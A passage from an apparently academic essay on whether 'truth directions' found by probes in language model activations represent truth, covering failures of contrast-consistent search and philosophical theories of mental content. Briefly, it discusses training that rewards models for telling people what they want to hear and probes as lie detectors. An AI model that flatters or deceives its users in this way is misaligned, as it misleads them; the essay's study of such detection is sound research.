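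In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. Their average output in the last layer was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and in the fourth from last it was 0.99 and 0.01. A probe that gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one has zero loss but is right about half the time. In the eighth layer from the end, the averages were 0.39 and 0.60, so negation does not explain the low loss there, but the probes in that layer were no better at identifying true sentences.

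Subtracting the averages in step 3 was supposed to prevent this, and for a linear probe it partly does. After the subtraction, the activations of the affirmative sentences and those of the negated sentences each average zero. The score w·h + b therefore averages b in both groups, so a linear probe can't give every affirmative sentence a positive score and every negated one a negative score. But the detailed figures come from probes with a hidden layer, which can also use other differences between the groups, such as the spread of their activations.

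This can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann report accuracy close to chance for all the versions they tried. But when Marks and Tegmark trained CCS on pairs of this kind, using statements about cities and their negations, it generalised about as well in the larger LLaMA-2 models as probes trained with labels. So a CCS probe can find a direction that tracks truth, but a low loss is no evidence that it has found one.

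### Any yes-or-no feature can have the lowest loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much more general than negation. Let h be any feature that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it outputs "yes" for exactly those questions with an even number of letters.

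Their second theorem starts from any existing probe. For each question where we want a different answer, we replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ and p⁻ were 0.99 and 0.01, they become 0.01 and 0.99, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The total loss stays the same if we use a corrected confidence loss that treats high and low probabilities alike, so any set of answers can have the same loss as the original set.

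The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to compute these functions, and that training may not find them. The first limitation rules out little when the training set is small. A thousand questions give 2,000 activations, and by Cover's formula a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of that many points. With more data, a linear probe can fit only features that the activations encode in a fairly simple way, and training tends to find the most prominent of these.

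To see which feature that would be, Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments with three models, including Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They compared CCS with two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means clustering sorts the data into groups of nearby points.

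In the first experiment, all three methods did well at classifying film reviews as positive or negative on ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. PCA and k-means now mostly detected which word had been added, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100 per cent accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

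In the second, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the review. Each text in a contrast pair also ended in "positive" or "negative", so, as Farquhar and colleagues note, the probes could have detected whether this word matched the one in Alice's opinion. This is a simpler explanation than that they had found a representation of what Alice believes.

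The third experiment avoided this by never stating Alice's opinion on the text. The task was to identify the text's topic. According to the prompt, Alice dislikes capitalism, so she always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics. PCA and k-means usually gave the right answer for both, so the failure was far from universal in this more realistic case.

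A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations. Labels stop a probe from learning about bananas, but they limit the training data to settled facts. Training without labels removes that limit, but the probe may then learn whatever is most prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more rules of logic and probability to CCS to improve it would remove silly features such as "Banana" but not the opinions of simulated people, which can also be logically consistent. Burns had suggested that there would be few such features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the opinions of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet.

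### Does consistency allow "true and commonly believed"?

Levinstein and Herrmann have their own argument that consistency can't isolate truth. Let x be a statement and let P be the claim that x has some further property, such as being commonly believed. For any probability function,

Pr(x ∧ P) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P) = 1

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The equation is correct, because "x is false or not commonly believed" is exactly the denial of "x is true and commonly believed". They conclude that a CCS probe could just as well track "true and commonly believed" as truth.

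However, the equation uses a different property for each half of the pair, while CCS applies the same probe to both. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would apply that property to the negation too. For example, "Bats are blind" is false and "Bats are not blind" is not commonly believed, so the probe gives both of them 0 and the consistency loss is 1, its maximum. CCS would therefore penalise this probe on every question where most people are wrong.

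To take advantage of the equation, the probe would have to give x a high score if x is true and commonly believed, and give ¬x a high score if ¬x is true or x is not commonly believed. It would therefore have to distinguish x from ¬x. It could do this using the word "not", and some of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did detect negation, but it would be odd for training to find a probe that combined negation, truth and common belief in this way.

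Their conclusion is safer for simpler properties. A probe for "commonly believed" gives "Bats are blind" 1 and "Bats are not blind" 0, so it incurs no consistency loss. Neither does a probe for the opinions of any person who accepts exactly one statement in each pair. A probe for acceptance by scientists would be consistent on settled questions but not on open ones. Scientists accept neither "There is life on Europa" nor its negation, so the probe would give both 0 and incur the maximum consistency loss. Open questions, which researchers can't label, could therefore help rule out some rivals.

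### Two contents that no probe can separate

Sometimes two candidate contents agree so closely that no probe could distinguish them. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found such a case while studying hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between several states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens, so to predict the next one as well as possible, the observer needs to estimate how likely each state is, given the tokens so far. Balcells and colleagues call these probabilities the belief state.

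They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes, and trained linear probes to recover the belief state. At the best layer, the probes explained 83 to 99 per cent of its variation. But a model that predicts text might represent only the probabilities of the next letter, and the probes might be computing the belief state from those.

Suppose there are three states, each of which emits its own letter with a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two with 0.1. If the belief state is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first letter has a probability of

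0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.45

and the other two have 0.31 and 0.24. In general, each letter's probability is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the probability of its state. Anyone who has one set of numbers can calculate the other, so a linear probe for either can be turned into an equally accurate probe for the other. Changing the activations does not help, because every change to one is also a change to the other. One family of processes in the study, Mess3, has this feature. Balcells and colleagues say that for Mess3 linear probes cannot distinguish whether a model represents belief states or next-letter probabilities.

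If two of the states give the same probabilities for the next letter but lead to different letters later on, the next-letter probabilities no longer determine the belief state. For two families of this sort, Wing and Strata, the probes recovered the belief state from the activations more accurately than any linear function of the true next-letter probabilities could, so the activations must contain more than those probabilities. For a fourth family, Arch, the probes were more accurate in this comparison for only about half the processes in most models.

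Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state encoded in the activations with a different one, and the models' predictions changed to match. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the belief state includes the information about the next letter, which could account for the whole change. They accept that the models might represent some other feature from which the belief state can be calculated.

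A belief state here is only a set of probabilities about a letter-generating process, so the study does not directly test whether models believe sentences. But it does show that the data, rather than the probe, may determine whether two contents can be separated. If researchers use only well-known facts, they cannot separate truth from common belief, just as they cannot separate the two quantities in Mess3. They need sentences for which truth and common belief differ.

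### What broader training data can rule out

Marks and Tegmark took this approach with negation. A close association between city and country coincides with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China", so it doesn't help a probe trained on both kinds of sentence. Probes trained on city statements and their negations generalised better than probes trained on the city statements alone, especially to negated statements about Spanish words. To test whether the wording alone could explain this result, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on short sequences of words instead of activations. The classifier's accuracy on the negated Spanish statements was 50 per cent, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes had reached 96 and 99 per cent in two LLaMA-2 models.

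Later work helps explain why earlier probes failed. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but from the middle layers onwards they ranked negated statements well. They also measured the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had identified. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general truth direction for about 10 per cent. By layer 12 the two shares were equal, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. The network seems to compute first whether the city and the country match, and then to account for the negation.

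In newer models, a single direction can be robust. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general truth direction once in Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, where it separated new true statements from false ones with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. However, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on altered versions of the original statements and concluded that such representations rely on superficial resemblance.

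Negation is thus no longer a good reason to doubt the best probes. The other rivals need other tests, and some are much easier to test than others:

| Rival property | A sentence that could separate it from truth | Can researchers label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commonly believed | "Bats are blind" | Yes |
| Stated in textbooks | "48,211 + 7,356 = 55,567" | Yes |
| True or ambiguous | "France is hexagonal" | Only as ambiguous |
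| Accepted by scientists | A truth that scientists reject | Not by relying on current science |

The obvious way to test whether a probe tracks truth or common belief is to use common misconceptions, which are widely believed but false. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and short questions, but acknowledged that the probes probably capture a mixture of objective truth and widely accepted belief.

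Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied a related case, falsehoods that people used to believe. One example is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which physicists accepted in Darwin's day. They compared these with falsehoods on the same topics that people at the time would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction that separated the two groups was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. Sturgeon and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents past acceptance and truth as distinct properties. The cosine alone is weak evidence in a space with so many dimensions, but the truth probe also gave the two groups similar scores, which is stronger evidence. This is evidence against the idea that the probe detects whatever large numbers of people have ever believed, but it could still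 detect what people believe now. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

Arithmetic can separate truth from what textbooks state, because nobody has printed most true sums. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the larger models, these probes were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish words. A probe that detected only what books state would have learned little from most of the comparisons. But Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were reliable mainly when the model only had to recall facts, and unreliable when it had to calculate and keep track of intermediate results. We would expect this if the direction represented something like "stated in reference works", but also if the model failed to work out the answers.

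A probe with only two answers handles ambiguous sentences poorly. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a probe has to classify contested and unknown claims as true or false, and recommends adding a third category, "neither". A probe with three categories could show whether the network treats "France is hexagonal" like a truth, a falsehood or neither.

Another property that can coincide with truth is the model's own judgement of what is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to answers the models had produced themselves. The probes' scores helped to predict whether a model would take back a wrong answer, which suggests that the probes may track the model's judgement. Like the finding about answer mass, this is stronger evidence against interpreting the direction as truth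 than against interpreting it as belief.

Acceptance by scientists is the hardest of these properties to rule out, because if scientists are wrong about something today, the labels will be wrong too. Past mistakes are easier to label, but a model trained on recent text has also been trained on the corrections. Researchers could instead write, for example, a story in which every engineer accepts that a bridge is safe but the narrator mentions a crack that none of them has seen. If the activation for "The bridge is safe" fell on the false side, the direction would not simply be tracking expert acceptance, at least within the story.

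If it fell on the true side, the result would be harder to interpret. People also rely on experts, and most of us believe that hydrogen has the atomic number 1 only because chemists say so. Our belief is still about hydrogen, and what chemists accept is our evidence for it. A network might likewise use expert acceptance as evidence of truth, or it might represent only the acceptance. Both could produce the same scores on every sentence in a dataset, so to choose between them we need an account of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

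## What theories of mental content say the direction represents

Suppose the activation for "Bats are blind" falls on the true side of a truth direction. The network has made a mistake if the direction represents truth, but not if it represents common belief. Philosophers have several theories of what gives a state its content, and these can imply different answers in cases like this one.

According to Chalmers, in many theories of mental content, a state's content depends on the information it carries (what it correlates with), on how the system uses it, or on both. In some theories, content also depends on the system's history or surroundings, which nobody can determine from its activations.

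### Correlation and the disjunction problem

In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a state carries the information that p if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given the state is 1. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), note that other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. To apply both definitions to a truth direction, take 100 sentences:

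| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 5 |
| False | 10 | 40 |

Suppose 60 of these fall on the true side, namely all 50 true sentences and the 10 that are false but widely believed. For a sentence on the true side, the probabilities are

P(true) = 50/60 ≈ 0.83

P(widely believed) = 55/60 ≈ 0.92

P(true or widely believed) = 60/60 = 1

Only "true or widely believed" meets Dretske's standard. On the weaker definition, the state carries information about all three properties, because it makes each more probable than it was across the whole set, where the probabilities were 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. So neither definition singles out truth. If the state means "true or widely believed", putting "Bats are blind" on the true side is not a mistake.

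Someone who sees a cow on a dark night may take it for a horse. But if the concept HORSE represents whatever triggers it, it represents "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person has made no mistake. A theory with this result can't account for such errors. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a related difficulty that Fodor raised. When you see a dog, the causal path to your brain runs through the light the dog reflects and the image on your retina. Your brain state correlates with the dog, the light and the image, so correlation alone doesn't explain why it represents the dog. In a language model, the path runs from bats to people who write about bats, then to their sentences, then to tokens and earlier activations. A position on the true side could correlate with something at any of these points.

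Dretske's answer was to look at the learning period. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a state represents that p if it carried the information that p at the end of that period, so anything else that triggers it later is an error. This might work for a child who learns "horse" from clear examples in daylight. A truth probe also learns from clear examples, but the network learned from text that includes many misconceptions. If "Bats are blind" was already on the true side when training ended, it isn't an error by Dretske's standard.

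Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. A mule painted to look like a zebra can trigger the concept ZEBRA, but only because zebras trigger it. If zebras stopped triggering it, painted mules would stop too, but zebras would still trigger it if painted mules did not. For the direction to represent truth, misconceptions would have to fall on the true side only because true sentences do. But the network may place sentences there because many writers assert them. Truths and misconceptions would then both depend on assertion, not on each other, and the direction would more likely represent "widely asserted" than "true". Researchers could investigate this by training small models on artificial text in which most writers are wrong about some topics.

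### The frog and what training selected for

A frog snaps at flies and at small pellets flicked past it, and certain cells in its visual system respond to both. If correlation determined content, these cells' activity would represent "fly or pellet". Teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan did much to develop in the 1980s, instead base content on the activity's function, meaning the effect that explains why selection favoured it. In the version in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), the activity represents flies because it helped the frog's ancestors by carrying information about flies, so a response to a pellet is an error.

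However, the same history can support a different answer. Toads hunt in a similar way, and according to Goldstein and Levinstein, Karen Neander held that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects because the state's function is to respond to them. A pellet is such an object, so a toad that snaps at one has represented it correctly, even though it isn't food.

Language models did not evolve, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection. Training tends to keep weights that reduce prediction error, as natural selection tends to keep traits that help an animal reproduce. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights specifically to reduce error, but they think this difference doesn't matter because both processes set a standard of success.

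Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment tests how much history matters to mental content. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a person. On a strict evolutionary theory, none of the copy's states represent anything. Landau and Keren report that Nicholas Shea accepts this for Swampman's first moments but thinks the states can acquire content as Swampman learns from feedback. Shea's view allows a network to acquire content through training. It also implies that if random numbers happened to match a trained model's weights exactly, a truth probe would give the same scores, but the direction would represent nothing.

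The direction's function then depends on what training selected for. Developers first train a model to predict text and then usually train it further to produce responses that people or other models rate highly. In a 2024 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein described this second stage as training models "to tell people what they want to hear", and saw no direct pressure to represent truth in either stage. Some later training rewards correctness more directly, for instance when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. The direction's function might therefore be to track what is true, what text is likely, or which answers raters approve of.

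### The objection that models only predict text

Some critics think the direction obviously represents text. Bender and colleagues (2021), whom Levinstein and Herrmann quote, called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022) argued that a basic language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether those words are true. He allowed that such a model contains knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does. Saying that Wikipedia "knew" Burundi was south of Rwanda is a figure of speech.

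Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make it. Similarly, tracking what is true could help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose next sentence is easier to predict if you understand some physics.

The frog example supports this reply. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but the frog's visual cells represent flies, or small dark things, because the cells help the frog reproduce by detecting these. Similarly, the fact that a model was selected only to predict text doesn't show that all its states represent text.

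The reply shows only that training could have selected for tracking truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that some environments create little pressure to have accurate beliefs, or even any beliefs. For instance, if an animal loses almost nothing by fleeing, it may do better to flee at every rustle than to find out what made the noise. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

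Texts whose writers are wrong matter most for deciding whether a truth direction represents what is true or what the writer believes. When a model is predicting an accurate encyclopedia, tracking either one works equally well. When it is predicting a post by someone who thinks bats are blind, only tracking the writer's opinion helps. Researchers could move the activation for "Bats are blind" towards the false side while the model reads such a post. If the model then predicted the rest of the post less well, this would show that a state that tracks the writer's opinion helps prediction, and training could have favoured it for that reason.

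Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model is some evidence for the reply. But the model could have learned a similar separation if its training text had grouped statements by whether a particular community accepted them, instead of by whether they were true.

Teleological theories can also support the view that the direction represents text. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, analyses a method that gives each word a vector, and concludes that the vectors describe the contexts in which words appear. That conclusion is plausible for a vector that stays the same wherever the word occurs, but it doesn't follow for an activation that combines information from a whole sentence with information from the weights. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, similarly argues that a whole model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which its makers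 construct, and does not directly represent the world. His argument leaves open whether a single state inside the model represents something other than text as a means to producing appropriate text.

Training on human ratings makes it harder to say what the direction represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that such training can give a model's states the kind of historical connection to the world that meaning requires. This is plausible if raters check the facts, because an answer's success then depends partly on how the world is. But raters may also reward answers for being pleasant or confident. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that such feedback should improve how well answers suit a conversation before it makes them more responsive to the facts. If so, "an answer people approve of" is at least as good a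 candidate as "a true answer" for what the later training selected.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, regardless of its training history. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it to predict text. A part of the network has a function if it contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows the part exists. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. On this view, the minerals had the function of forming those plates even though the Romans knew nothing about them.

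If a truth direction helps such a chatbot answer correctly by carrying information about truth, it represents truth, and placing "Bats are blind" on the true side is an error. But if a company used the same weights only to write horoscopes, the direction might no longer represent truth. The proposal suits an engineer checking whether a part works as intended. It is less suitable for lie detection, where we want to know what the model takes to be true regardless of how people use it.

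### Inferences that would show the state means "true"

On an inferential-role theory, a state's content depends on what the system infers from it. Chalmers thinks theories based on use work better than theories based on correlation for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, though they often leave it unclear exactly what a state represents. Truth is also abstract, so its inferential role is worth testing.

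If it is true that a museum is closed on Mondays, it follows that you can't visit on a Monday. If most people think it is closed on Mondays, this follows only if they are right. A researcher could describe an invented museum to a model, add that people are usually wrong about its opening hours, and then move the activation for "The museum is closed on Mondays" to the true side. The model should then answer two questions differently depending on what the state means:

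| Question | State means "true" | State means "widely believed" |
|---|---|---|
| Can Maria visit on Monday? | Changes to "no" | Should not change to "no" |
| Do most people think it is closed on Mondays? | Need not change | Changes to "yes" |

Truths also combine differently from popular opinions. If two statements are true, the statement that joins them with "and" is true too. But if 60 per cent of people believe one statement and 60 per cent believe the other, as few as 20 per cent may believe both. So if the direction represents truth, a researcher who moves two statements to the true side should find that the joined statement moves there too.

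Levinstein and Herrmann give a similar reason for starting with negation. Formal theories of belief cover a statement's negation as well as the statement, so a model's attitudes to the two should fit together. The early probes failed this test, while the general direction that Bürger and colleagues found does much better. However, correct scores for a statement and its negation don't show that the network inferred one from the other, because it might have looked up each separately.

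Marks and Tegmark's interventions are better evidence, because they changed the model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE" or the reverse. But that answer is only one of the things that should change when a model treats a statement as true. If shifting the activations for "The museum is closed on Mondays" changed the answer to "TRUE" but the model still recommended a Monday visit, the shifted state would play only a small part of the role of representing truth.

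Even a full set of logical inferences would leave some rival interpretations of what a state represents. A perfectly consistent person's opinions combine in the same way as truths, so a state meaning "Darwin would accept this" could pass the tests for "and" and "not". To rule out that interpretation, researchers would need to test whether the model relies on the state when Darwin's opinions are irrelevant.

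### Twin Earth and identical activations

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that two groups of people can draw the same inferences with a word and still refer to different things. They use Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and seas is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both say the same things about "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Externalists conclude that what a word or thought is about depends partly on the world around the speaker.

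Suppose each planet has a language model. Both models start from the same random weights and train on their planet's texts from before the discovery of chemistry. These texts are identical letter for letter, so the models' weights and activations will be identical too. If someone brings a bottle of H₂O to Twin Earth, "This bottle contains water" is true in Earth's English and false in Twin Earth's. A truth probe gives the sentence the same score in both models, so the score is accurate for one and inaccurate for the other.

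Here the difference comes from the word "water", and the direction could still represent truth on both planets. In a variation that affects the direction itself, two worlds have identical libraries, but the books are accurate records of a town in one world and novels about a town that never existed in the other. Two networks trained on these libraries could again be identical. On a teleological theory, the direction might represent what is true of the town in one network, and only what is true in the stories in the other. If this is right, a complete description of a network's activations and weights would not be enough to determine whether a direction represents truth.

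Chalmers suggests several ways for researchers to deal with externalism. They can include facts about the environment when they interpret a system, although they may not know all the relevant facts or how best to describe them. They can look for narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. Or they can combine the two, using environmental facts where they have them and a fairly narrow description elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

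In the example of the two libraries, the narrow content of a position on the true side might be "this is so in the situation these texts describe". Both networks would share this content, and it would explain their identical outputs. That is enough for many purposes, but someone who wants to know whether a model is right about the real world also needs to know whether its training texts describe the real world. Researchers usually know roughly where those texts came from, so this is less of a problem in practice than the thought experiment suggests.

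### Whether a model can inherit the meaning of "true"

A related objection is that a model trained only on text has no contact with the world. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people often refer to things they have had no contact with. Suppose Luke first hears of the mathematician Peano when he reads "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from other people, whose use of the name traces back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their marks would refer to nobody, because they would lack this history.

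The text that a model learns from has the same kind of history. If the model belongs to our linguistic community, its word "Peano" can refer to Peano even if all its information about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models belong to it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such implicit intention may be necessary. But young children meet this requirement without thinking about reference, and whether language models meet it is an open question.

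Their argument concerns the words in a model's output, such as "Peano", which people passed down to the model. People didn't pass down the truth direction, but they did pass down the word "true". If the model uses the direction to decide when to apply that word, the direction might inherit the word's content.

This would help with sentences like "Bats are blind". Many people can't tell elms from beeches, but when they call an elm a "beech", they say something false, because they use the word for whatever experts call a beech. Similarly, a model might be unable to tell truths from common misconceptions and still mean "true" by "true". The direction's score for "Bats are blind" would then be an error, even if the direction correlated better with common belief than with truth. This defence requires that the model belong to our linguistic community, and it needs evidence that the direction controls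 how the model uses "true". Marks and Tegmark's results provide some of that evidence.

Even if the direction meant "true", it might be a poor guide to the facts. Reynolds argues that having content is different from being able to correct errors. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same content whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that produced a typical-looking number. Checking the instrument against known samples can expose a mistake, but a model that works from text alone has no such check.

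### What Goldstein and Levinstein's argument leaves open

Goldstein and Levinstein do not choose between these theories. They list five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

- Their activations carry information about the world.
- These activations affect the output.
- They take part in something like ordinary reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
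- They result from a process of selection.

Their main example is OthelloGPT, a network that learned Othello from lists of moves. In the original experiments, probes recovered the contents of each square with a 1.7 per cent error rate. When researchers edited the activations to change a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to fit, even for positions that could never arise in a legal game. In another test, they left all games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the network did just as well on those games. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention evidence that the network chooses moves using thousands of specific rules, which makes its reasoning look less like a person's.

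This is a good case that the network represents the board, but a similar argument for a truth direction would be weaker. The board has a rich structure, as do the relations between colours, which Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss. A single direction only orders sentences, and likelihood, popularity and confidence can order them too. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what a state refers to.

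A network can also represent facts without representing truth. OthelloGPT can represent that a certain square has a black piece on it without labelling any statement as true. A language model might represent that Paris is in France, and use this to answer questions, without a state that means "true" for sentences in general.

In a footnote, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model must tag sentences as true or false, and use the tags to determine its output, before it can have beliefs. They say they do not yet have a full answer, and cite both the early truth probes and Levinstein and Herrmann's criticisms of them. They think such tags would not be enough on their own, because a believer also needs fairly stable dispositions to act. In their view, the most serious reason to doubt that a model has beliefs may be that small changes in the prompt change its behaviour.

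## Rival interpretations that fit the same evidence

When several accounts of what a truth direction represents all fit the evidence, one may be right even though we can't tell which. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It is also possible that no fact makes any one of them right, which is called indeterminacy. For example, Shakespeare either sneezed on his tenth birthday or didn't, although nobody knows which. There is no such fact about Hamlet, because he is a character in a play that doesn't include this detail.

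Better data and more interventions can reduce underdetermination. If it is indeterminate what a network believes, no experiment will produce a single answer.

### Which end of the direction means "true"

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) provides a simple example. Its probe gives each question a probability p⁺ with the answer "yes" and p⁻ with the answer "no". Suppose we reverse the probe by replacing every probability p with 1 − p. For a linear probe this only means changing the signs of w and b. The consistency loss, which we can write as (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², becomes

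((1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

so it stays the same. The confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², becomes min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². If the two probabilities add up to 1, then 1 − p⁺ is p⁻ and 1 − p⁻ is p⁺, so this loss stays the same too. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, and the total loss is 0.01 both times.

Replacing each probability p with 1 − p can change the confidence loss if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The loss is 0.09 for the pair 0.9 and 0.3, but 0.01 for the reversed pair, 0.1 and 0.7. This gives a slight advantage, unrelated to truth, to probes whose probabilities are too low over probes whose probabilities are too high.

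This is why an outside interpreter has to decide which end of the direction means "true", usually by checking sentences already known to be true or false.

The interpreter needs less than that to tell whether a probe is reversed. The symmetry exists because a yes-or-no question has one right answer and one wrong one. If a question has k possible answers and exactly one is right, their probabilities should add up to 1. After the reversal they add up to k − 1, which equals 1 only if k is 2. A reversed probe that was otherwise accurate would give a high probability to Paris being in each country except France. Someone who had never heard of Paris could see that the probe was reversed, as long as they knew that a city is in only one country.

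The two losses don't determine which interpretation is right, but a little more evidence does. To use that evidence, the interpreter has to know what the sentences mean, including that "is in" relates a city to only one country. Some philosophers have argued that there is no fact about what anyone's sentences mean.

### Quine's rabbit

W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to rabbits and no to an owl. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a second linguist could explain the same answers by translating "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is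 also a part of one.

The linguists could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal. But the linguists also had to translate the local phrase for "is the same as". If it means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" means a rabbit part.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that the evidence for any scientific theory also fits rival theories, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees and tables. Quine answered that translation is different because both translations would still fit even if we accepted one complete theory of nature as settled, so there would be no further fact for a translator to get right or wrong.

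That answer depends on which facts are relevant to meaning. For Quine, these are the speaker's dispositions to agree or disagree with sentences. In *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, Nimtz (2005) notes that the argument relies on the premise that language use, described purely as behaviour, is all that determines what words refer to.

Researchers who study a language model needn't accept this premise, because they can also look inside the model. Suppose a model has learned the rabbit speaker's language and reads a story about two gavagais. It would favour "rabbit" if the model kept one set of information for each animal and updated that set whenever the story mentioned an ear or a foot, and "rabbit part" if it kept a separate set for each ear and foot. A follower of Quine could still redescribe the first result as information about parts that belong together, but that translation would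 need an extra assumption to explain how the model organises its information, so the two translations would no longer fit the evidence equally well.

### Davidson and the principle of charity

Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, asked how an interpreter could work out both what a stranger believes and what their words mean, a task he called radical interpretation. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that the interpreter has to work them out together, because what people say depends on both. If someone says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, the sentence could mean that it is raining. It could also mean that it is snowing, if the speaker always mistakes rain for snow.

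Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter should assume that the speaker is rational and has beliefs that make sense in the circumstances, which here means believing that it is raining when it is. The interpreter can still attribute a false belief when that makes better sense of what the speaker does.

Suppose a woman uses the word "blue" for emeralds and many other things we call green. We could say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought that no fact makes one of these interpretations right and the other wrong, as long as we apply whichever we choose consistently. He compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. We can measure temperature in either, and this is no reason to doubt that temperature is real.

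The comparison works less well for the emeralds than Davidson suggests. The two temperature scales always give the same answer about which of two objects is hotter, but the two interpretations differ on whether the woman has made a mistake. When we use a truth probe, we often want to know whether the model has made a mistake. If the probe classifies "Emeralds are blue" as true, the model may have a false belief about emeralds, or it may use "blue" in an unusual way.

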